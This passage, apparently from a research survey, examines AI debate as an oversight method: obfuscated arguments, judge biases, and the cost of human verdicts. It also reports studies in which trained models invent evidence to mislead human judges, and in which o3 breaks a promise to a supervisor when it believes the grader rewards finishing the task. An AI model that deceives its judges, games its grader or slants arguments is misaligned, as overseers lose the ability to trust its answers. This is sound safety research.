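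The drawback is that Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable system might reach correct answers for which no argument of manageable length exists. The prime-counting game avoided this problem because Alice gave totals instead of listing the primes, and the debate filled in detail only where the two sides disagreed. Such *recursive* debates could in principle cover far larger arguments, but people found a weakness when they tried them.

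### A hundred steps and one hidden flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on further debates between people about physics problems. They had stopped the dishonest debater's simpler tactics, such as evading questions and shifting the meaning of a word. They couldn't stop one other tactic, in which the dishonest debater built a long argument containing a fatal error without knowing where the error was.

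Suppose a liar supports a false answer with a hundred steps, all of which must be right for the conclusion to follow, and one of them is wrong. The honest debater has solved the problem another way and knows the conclusion is false, but can't tell which step is wrong. The best objection they can make is that each step has about a 1% chance of being the wrong one. The debate then continues on just one of the steps, and 99 times out of 100 that step is correct.

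Now suppose an honest debater gives a hundred-step argument for a true answer, and a dishonest opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge sees almost the same thing as with the false argument: a long argument, a vague objection, and a step that holds up when checked. To have a 95% chance of finding the single flaw in the false argument, the judge would have to check 95 of the hundred steps. Even if the judge is 99% sure of each step, and the chances are independent, the probability that all hundred are right is only 37%.

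Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe for such arguments. To defend an answer, a debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then supports the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever they need.

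Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, but a liar can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. They didn't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments with that structure. The physics arguments worried them more, because honest ones were also long. After expanding less than half of the argument in two honest examples, they already had about 30 claims in one and more than 20 in the other.

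The honest debater can find it difficult to justify telling the judge that an argument looks suspicious, because an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to defend step by step to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate with limited debaters can establish only what those debaters could have written out and checked in full. In complexity terms, this shrinks the set of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also toss coins. Their evidence is a set of worked examples from a handful of physics questions, with no figure for how often the tactic succeeds. The examples show that people can produce such arguments in ordinary language, which until then had been a theoretical worry.

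### Betting on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debate so that the opponent, Bob, no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
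4. The debate continues with that claim, until it reaches one that a person can judge.

In the hundred-step example, Bob can give every step a 99% probability of being true, which is what one expects if one unknown step is wrong. Alice, who built the argument, now has to show that one of these numbers is off, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she says that 99% is too low for step 40, over many debates the step she picks will be true about 99% of the time, as Bob estimated.

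This can hurt honest provers. If all hundred steps are true and Bob again says 99% for each, he is wrong by only one percentage point per step, which is too little for Alice to exploit. Yet together his doubts are enough to defeat the conclusion. The guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions still hold after small changes in the probabilities of the individual claims. For a program, Alice might provide so many overlapping tests that doubts about any one of them hardly matter.

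When a stable argument exists and Alice can solve its parts, she can win honestly against any estimator. An honest Bob with computing power comparable to a dishonest Alice's can beat her on average, even if her argument is unstable. A true answer loses if only unstable arguments support it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but it would also teach a system to avoid some correct answers.

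The guarantee for Bob is weaker than in the 2023 work. It holds on average over many questions, so individual lies can get through. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds the best response to it (a *Stackelberg equilibrium*), whereas in self-play both sides keep changing their strategies. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined as co-authors.

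### A first attempt with real models

Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails*, presented at a symposium of the AI association AAAI, as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and Guan and Hou later repeated the training with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. Larger commercial models judged the final claims by majority vote.

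Almost nothing improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator rated nearly every claim close to 50%. Guan and Hou list the assumptions that failed: calibrated estimates, stable arguments, players who respond well to each other, and a reliable final judge.

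Guan and Hou call these failures structural and say that scale doesn't explain them, but their evidence doesn't support that. The prover hardly changed during training, so it learned neither to cheat nor to play the game. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 training rounds. The training also departed from the theory, because the estimator learned directly from the judge's labels instead of by playing against the prover. Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the method and that they never tested arguments with hidden flaws. Their study does show that correct incentives don't help models that can't yet break a claim into sensible parts.

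### Outlawing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the earlier prover-estimator paper, gives simpler rules with a stronger guarantee. Alice again divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can pick one part for further debate or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If that objection is correct, Alice loses immediately.

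Suppose a claim counts as established when most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is in fact false, Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error by picking one at random. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper could overturn her case, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only one in 50. He would object that her case is too sensitive.

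Li and colleagues measure this with the *fractional block sensitivity*, *ρ*. Each part of the argument gets a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is *ρ*. With 66 supporting papers, each can have a weight of 1/17, which makes *ρ* about 3.9. In the hundred-step argument, any single error is fatal, so every step needs a weight of 1 and *ρ* is 100. If Bob picks a part at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false one, even if he doesn't know which parts are false.

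Over *d* levels of debate, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. If *ρ* is at most 4 and there are three levels, his chance is at least 1 in 64. Because an honest Alice never loses, they can repeat the debate to raise that chance, and 191 repetitions bring it to at least 95%. By comparison, if an argument divides into 99 parts at each of three levels, Bob would have to check 970,299 claims to cover the whole bottom level.

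Unlike prover-estimator debate, these rules work for each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But they cover the same class of problems, and a hundred-step proof with no redundancy still loses even if every step is right. Li and colleagues proved that no rules can do substantially better on such arguments as long as human judgment remains a black box that only answers questions. This limit matters in practice because mathematical proofs and working programs often depend on every step.

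### True statements can still mislead

A debater can also mislead the judge without saying anything false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model in which lying is impossible. The world is a list of features, the question depends on some of them, and each statement reveals one. The judge updates correctly on every fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. If each debater can make as many statements as there are relevant features, the true answer wins, since either side can reveal everything that matters. If there is even one more relevant feature than each debater can reveal, the verdict can be completely wrong in the worst case.

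They describe three kinds of difficult question:

- In an *unfair* question, one side has much more to prove. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its bolts are sound, and the judge initially gives each bolt an even chance. All 20 are sound, but each debater has only ten statements. The honest one shows ten sound bolts while the opponent talks about the paint. The judge now puts the probability that the bridge is safe at 1 in 1,024.
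- In an *unstable* question, the last fact can reverse everything. If the question is whether the number of cracked bolts is odd, a single unseen bolt leaves the judge at 50%.
- In a question with *distracting evidence*, one side can raise an unlikely problem that takes the other side several statements to explain away, until time runs out.

Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each side then presents its strongest points and the order doesn't matter, though the verdict can still be inaccurate because of evidence that neither side had time to present. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by swapping who speaks first. If the outcome changes a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

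Even when the verdict is correct, debaters have some freedom in what else they convey. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and can do so with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, a point that nobody asked the judge to decide. They analysed this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice reports probabilities. If she shifts every report slightly in one direction, each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully, and her chance of winning hardly changes. But the shifts add up over a long debate and can convey substantial information about the second point.

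As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over a run of recent steps, where a steady bias stands out from random noise. This gives the judge more to check and stops only that strategy. Their measure also counts any information that reaches the judge, whether or not it is true or the judge notices it. It shows that debaters have room to pursue a hidden aim, but not how much harm they could do.

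### The judge's last question

All the guarantees for debate in this section assume that the judge is right about the final small question. In the PSPACE theorem, the judge is a program whose output defines the correct answer. The query-counting result assumes a judge who never misreads a logic gate. Prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity rules end by comparing a claim with human judgment, and they treat that judgment as the truth. Doubly-efficient debate allows people to disagree but takes their average answer as correct, and Holland and colleagues build on the same assumption. Kovařík and Carey's judge can verify any single feature.

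Occasional random mistakes by the judge would do little harm. If a judge gets the last question wrong 10% of the time at random, a majority of three independent verdicts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But repetition doesn't remove consistent mistakes. Under cross-examination, Bob chooses which step the judge will check, so if Alice's argument has a thousand correct steps and the judge reliably misjudges one of them, Bob can name that step and win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left as an open problem whether any form of debate can tolerate a judge who is wrong about some fixed set of questions, as a person with a settled bias would be.

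## What changes when a person's verdict decides who wins?

A board game's scoring rule has six properties that make it useful for training, and a person's verdict on a debate falls short of the rule on all six.

| | Score of a Go game | Person's verdict on a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same board always gets the same score | Two people may disagree, and one person may decide differently tomorrow |
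| Instant | A program can score a board in the middle of its search | The judge has to read the debate first |
| Free | Scoring another game costs almost nothing | Every verdict takes someone's time |
| Complete | Every final board has a score | The judge may have no basis for choosing |
| Beyond the players' influence | Players change the board but not the counting | Debaters win by influencing the judge |
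| Identical with the goal | The higher score is what winning means | The judge may choose the wrong answer |

A Go program that gets better at winning also gets better at Go. In a debate judged by a person, the reward depends only on who wins, not on whether the winning answer is correct. A model can therefore earn more reward by finding better answers or by becoming more persuasive whatever its answer is. The reward rises in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart.

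### Random and systematic errors

A judge who misreads a sentence makes a *random* error, which is equally likely to help either debater, but one who is impressed by long arguments makes a *systematic* error that helps whoever writes more.

People's verdicts vary a good deal. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had computer science and engineering students judge whether programs were correct. The correlation between different students' verdicts was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. To the extent that such disagreement is random, it slows training without biasing it, because the mistakes cancel out over many debates, just as they do over several votes on one debate.

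When a judge's errors are systematic, more debates make things worse. Suppose one style of argument wins 61% of debates and another wins 60%. A person would not notice the difference, but after about 19,000 debates in each style, it exceeds two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. An 8.6-point difference reaches that threshold after about 250 debates in each style. Training doesn't explicitly compare styles this way, but even a small advantage adds up over millions of games. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit that source's flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

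Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct, and the best of them was right 89.55% of the time. Three judges that accurate would reach about 97% by majority vote if their errors were independent. But the best of ten three-judge juries reached 89.61%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

Groups of people may judge more accurately than individuals. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them were likely to know. After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% for single judges and from 45.8% to 65.3% for groups using weighted voting, so most of the groups' gain probably came from the debate rather than the vote. No method of pooling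 verdicts significantly improved the accuracy of panels of model judges. Discussion could also spread mistakes. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, though in diverse panels the opposite was true.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error. The institute wants researchers to test whether it helps to weight verdicts by the judges' confidence, let judges talk to one another, or give them more time. If judges take longer, the same budget pays for fewer verdicts.

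### A game with a slanted style

A small game shows how a judge's systematic error affects self-play. One debater argues for the true answer and the other for a false one, and the true side wins 60% of debates when both argue plainly. Either side can also slant its argument, for example by padding it or filling it with jargon, which raises its chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this average shift with human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, and the other numbers are invented. The table gives the true side's chance of winning.

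| | False side argues plainly | False side slants |
|---|---|---|
| True side argues plainly | 60% | 51.4% |
| True side slants | 68.6% | 60% |

Slanting gains a debater 8.6 points whatever the opponent does, so self-play leads both sides to slant. The true side wins 60% of the time, as before, so a developer who checked only the accuracy of the verdicts wouldn't notice that the model has learned to slant. The model may go on slanting when it answers users.

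The result is worse if slanting helps the false side more. Suppose slanting raises the false side's win rate by 20 points, because that side has more to distract the judge from, and still raises the true side's by 8.6. When both slant, the true side wins 60 + 8.6 − 20 = 48.6% of debates.

If each debater can choose which answer to defend, the false answer is the better choice whichever one the opponent picks. Two debaters who defend the same answer each win half the time. When they defend different answers, the one defending the false answer wins 51.4% of the time and the other wins 48.6%. A model that is free to choose its side therefore learns to argue for the false answer.

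Let *a* be the true side's margin above 50% in plain debates, and let *s*ₜ and *s*ᶠ be the points that slanting adds for the true and the false side. When both slant, the true side wins more than half of the debates only if

*a* > *s*ᶠ − *s*ₜ

In the second example *a* is 10 and the difference is 11.4. A judge who is easily swayed can still reward the truth, provided that both sides can sway the judge about equally. A judge who is hard to sway can fail if the truth has only a small advantage to begin with. (Adding percentage points is a simplification, since no side can win more than 100% of debates.)

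Liu and colleagues averaged their figure over both sides, so it does not show whether false answers gain more from slant than true ones. They also told their debaters which styles to use, and did not test whether debaters would learn those styles through training.

### What millions of verdicts would cost

Liu and colleagues paid each judge $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, which included instructions, a practice round, one debate and a questionnaire. Applied to the self-play runs that mastered Go and chess, the same rates give these totals:

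| Training run | Games | Years of full-time judging | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 610 | $22 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 3,600 | $130 million |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 5,500 | $200 million |

These totals may overstate the cost of training by debate. An experienced judge would work faster, and a language model that can already argue may need far fewer games than a program that starts with random moves. At the same rate, a hundred thousand debates would cost $450,000, which a large developer could afford.

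However, those judges read short debates about detective stories. Kenton and colleagues point out that a single attempt at a long task can now run to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments a language model processes. Reading one million tokens would take a person about 50 hours.

Human verdicts are also too slow to use inside a search. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move. If a debater simulated that many continuations before each statement, and a person spent 15 minutes judging each continuation, every statement would require 400 hours of judging.

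### Substitutes for the human judge

Developers therefore use a model in place of the person for most verdicts. One such model is the reward model, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed for tasks without a clear winner or score.

The approach relies on results being easier for people to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that yes-or-no questions can be an exception, because checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. They expected judging to be easier again if the system also had to explain its answer, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to find. Debate depends on a similar hope.

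A reward model learns people's systematic errors along with their good judgment, and it adds errors of its own, particularly on arguments unlike those in its training data. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows how closely a substitute for human judges can copy their mistakes. They replaced their student judges with a simple check of whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The check's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between students. Actual correctness predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

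The other common substitute for a human judge is a weaker language model, which needs written instructions but no new human verdicts. In the 2026 debate-training experiments, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language, but such an instruction doesn't make a judge immune to it. When they trained a model with this judge but no opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

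The wording of the judge's instructions can also introduce errors. Elasky and colleagues told their judge to check each solution independently and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. When there was no critic, these instructions led a judge with 35 billion parameters to overrule correct proposers. Simpler instructions made little difference to a judge with 122 billion parameters.

Replacing the human judge with a model also changes how human values enter the training. A human judge applies them in every verdict. A reward model learns them from people's verdicts, and Leike and colleagues deliberately left open whose verdicts those should be. When a language model is the judge, its verdicts depend on its instructions and the preferences it learned in its own training. Kenton and colleagues see the human role as designing the rules of the debate, auditing the results and revising the rules.

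Judging instructions give the few people who write them far more influence than any individual judge would have. For example, Kenton and colleagues' judge had to reject any solution that cited an advanced result without proving it, and the judge could decide which results were advanced. A correct solution could lose because it cited a true theorem without proof. An audit can show how often this happens in mathematics with known answers, but an essay has no answer key, so auditors would have to rely on their own judgment.

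### Training on approval without an opponent

Wen and colleagues' main experiment shows how far human approval can diverge from correctness. They distinguished three rewards that people often conflate when discussing human feedback: whether an answer is right, whether a person approves of it, and the score from the automatic substitute for human judgment used in training.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions from the reading test QuALITY by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained a second model of similar size to write programs. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on this kind of argument and one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. Afterwards, people judged each model's output from before and after training, with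 three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

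Correctness barely improved. The acceptance rates cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is between wrong answers to the same tasks.

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. In one case it defended a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, which the judge cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so judges relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of these. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt at the same problem.

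Lack of effort by the judges doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). When Wen and colleagues repeated the training with actual correctness as the reward, correctness rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. After the ordinary training, judges also accepted more wrong answers to the reading questions with complete confidence, so giving confident verdicts more weight would have made that reward worse.

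The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and judges with more time might have caught more of the errors. The experiment also had no opponent. In a debate, the other side would have a reason to point out that the statistics were invented, although the judge would still have to believe the objection.

### Learning what the grader rewards

Wen and colleagues' models picked up habits that happened to win approval. A more capable model may also form beliefs about whatever is grading it and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed:

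1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. According to these, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The second copy read documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy tends towards the style that it believes the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader over the users.

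They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. This trend was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law, training made little difference.

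In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents that described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. When the documents swapped the two preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

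Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one feature of coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 points, compared with 86 points in a version trained to exploit faulty tests. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

The grader in these documents was an automatic code checker, so the results don't show how models behave towards a human judge or in a debate. Reward-seeking would do no harm in Go, because a program that aimed only to be scored the winner would play good Go. It matters when the verdict and the goal differ, or when there is no longer a verdict, as when a user sees only the answer after debate training. A model that argued honestly only because the judge rewarded it would then have no reason to.

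### Human conventions in Diplomacy

Agents trained by self-play can play badly with people even when exact rules decide who wins. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack often needs another player's support, and the supporting order has to match the attack exactly, so players depend on shared expectations about who will do what.

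In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play in a version of Diplomacy without conversation. In a two-player variant, it beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the seven-player game, equally good players would average 14.3%. One DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored 1.1%. Even two DORAs from separate training runs were incompatible, with each scoring between 3% and 8% when it played with six copies of the other.

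Equilibrium play is safe in two-player zero-sum games, but not when players need one another's cooperation, because many sets of conventions can be stable and people use only a few of them. DORA learned to play well among copies of itself.

The remedy was to tie the program to human behaviour. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied this idea to planning during a game, and Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built it into self-play. They first trained a policy *τ* to imitate human players. The program's own policy *π* then had to maximise

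*u*(*π*) − *λ* · *D*(*π* ‖ *τ*)

Here *u* is the expected score. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both policies choose every move with the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number *λ* sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play. Starting from human play was not enough, because programs then trained by unrestricted self-play drifted away from human moves.

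The resulting program, Diplodocus, entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, with six people and one program in each game. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, its two versions ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. Their average scores of 26% and 27% were about twice DORA's 13%, but the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people.

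*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a program that could also negotiate in English. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. One part of Cicero learned to plan moves through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Another part learned to write messages by imitating players in about 40,000 human games with conversation. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor.

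### Would the same remedy work for debate?

Penalizing a model for departing from human writing would help keep its arguments readable and discourage tricks that no human writer uses. Developers already use a similar penalty in much of their training on human feedback to keep the model close to the version they started with.

Researchers working on Diplomacy needed human data only to learn how people play, because the rules still determined who had won. In a debate, a person, or a model that imitates people, decides who wins. Making the debaters write more like people does not correct the judge's mistakes. It also doesn't keep the debaters from slanting their arguments, since people do that too.

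The best policy under the penalty chooses each option with a probability proportional to *τ* · e^(*u*/*λ*), where *τ* is how often people choose it and *u* is its chance of winning, from 0 to 1. Suppose people slant 10% of their arguments, and slanting adds 8.6 percentage points to the chance of winning. A model following this policy would slant 11% of its arguments when *λ* = 1, 21% when *λ* = 0.1, and over 99% when *λ* = 0.01.

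A strong penalty therefore keeps slant close to the human level. It equally suppresses an honest argument that people rarely make, if that argument has the same advantage as slant. This is a serious loss on questions that people can't answer themselves, where the best arguments may be unfamiliar. Leike and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

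Cicero is also a weaker precedent for debate than it might seem from its fluent English. It used self-play to plan moves and learned to write by imitating people, whereas debate uses self-play to train the arguments. A developer could instead train debaters to keep their arguments close to a selection of honest human ones. But someone would first have to make that selection, which is as hard as judging the debate when the question is one whose answer people cannot check.

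## Does playing against oneself settle on good play?

The guarantees for debate apply to players who already play well. Training has to produce such players, and in some games self-play never does, even when the rules are exact.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. If a program always plays rock, a copy trained to beat it learns paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Each version beats the one before, which looks like steady progress in the training record, but the fourth version is the same as the first. Games like this are called *non-transitive* because scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors loses to rock. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability.

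One remedy is *fictitious play*, a method from 1951 in which each new version trains against a mixture of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all versions then approaches an equilibrium, although the latest version may keep changing. This is inconvenient for language models because a developer would rather release one model than a random choice among thousands of old ones.

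### The spinning top

Self-play works well in Go and chess, although both also contain cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest why in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, where they picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height stands for general strength, and width for how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in circles. The top is widest in the middle, where players have many styles that counter each other. Near the tip, the stronger player usually wins regardless of style.

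The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player first places stones on its own half of the board to signal a number. Both then consult a table that lists which number should win, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including an enormous cycle. No person would play this way, but a learning program could spend a long time moving among less absurd strategies of middling strength.

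To test this picture, the team sampled about 1,000 search programs of varying strength for each of several games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board. They then simulated training against a fixed number of past opponents, replacing the oldest at each step with the weakest strategy that beat the group on average. When the group was small, training kept cycling through the same strategies. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, training reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 records of people playing Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

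Some games that theorists invented, such as Blotto, don't narrow towards the top, and in a few of them the cycling continues however many past opponents a player trains against. Czarnecki and colleagues think the narrowing shape is typical of games that people enjoy, which reward practice and allow many styles. Their argument doesn't guarantee that debate has this shape.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Its strategies counter one another so much that DeepMind didn't rely on plain self-play. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, instead trained their program, AlphaStar, in a league of 12 agents with three roles:

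- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played against themselves and against past players from the whole league. They most often met the opponents that they were losing to.
- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters played against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The training procedure periodically reset the exploiters to a network that imitated human players, so they would look for new weaknesses. The league ran for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. In a smaller comparison, plain self-play also produced a highly rated agent, but it was more likely to lose to its own past versions.

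AlphaStar played its test games under an anonymous account, so its human opponents couldn't study its play and prepare against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't measure how easily someone could exploit it over repeated games.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo's network and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

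The first adversary won through a quirk of the scoring rules. It left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and a human opponent would treat these stones as dead. KataGo passed as though it had won, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the rules KataGo had trained with, the stray stones cancelled its points for that territory. Playing without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games to an adversary trained with 0.13% as much computation.

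The team then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captured the whole ring because KataGo responded to the threat too late. It won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a level well beyond the best humans. Against the unpatched version with 10 million simulations, it still won 72%. Human experts learned the strategy and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs.

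The adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversaries play so badly that even amateurs beat them. Wang and colleagues point out that such cycles should be rare among strong players if real games resemble spinning tops, with the strongest play at the tip. KataGo may be further from the tip than its results suggest, since those came against opponents who were trying to play good Go. An equilibrium player would hold its own against every opponent, including a strange one.

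Repairing the flaw proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developer had added positions with rings to its self-play games. The resulting networks resisted the original attack, but a new ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even with 65,536 simulations per move. A different attack tricked an earlier network into giving away two stones, and won 91% at 512 simulations.
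2. The researchers alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it 81% of the time at 512 simulations.
3. They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, a vision transformer. It fell to ring attacks as well.

With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A player whose only opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way may have little reason to explore unusual positions. Similarly, two copies of a language model in a debate could both fail to attack a certain kind of bad argument. Training would then not teach the model to stop using that argument, and the win rates would still look as even as they should.

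### Verdicts that go in circles

A judge's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and each beats the next 60% of the time. The table gives the win rate of the answer on the left.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% |

If the policy always answers A, the best reply is C. The best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. A model that always learns the best reply to its previous version therefore never settles.

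Now let the policy give the three answers with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. Against this policy, the win rates in per cent are

A: 50 + 10(*b* − *c*)  B: 50 + 10(*c* − *a*)  C: 50 + 10(*a* − *b*)

An opponent can exploit the policy by giving any answer that wins against it more than half the time. This is impossible only when *a*, *b* and *c* are equal, so the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time.

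Such cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of users rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

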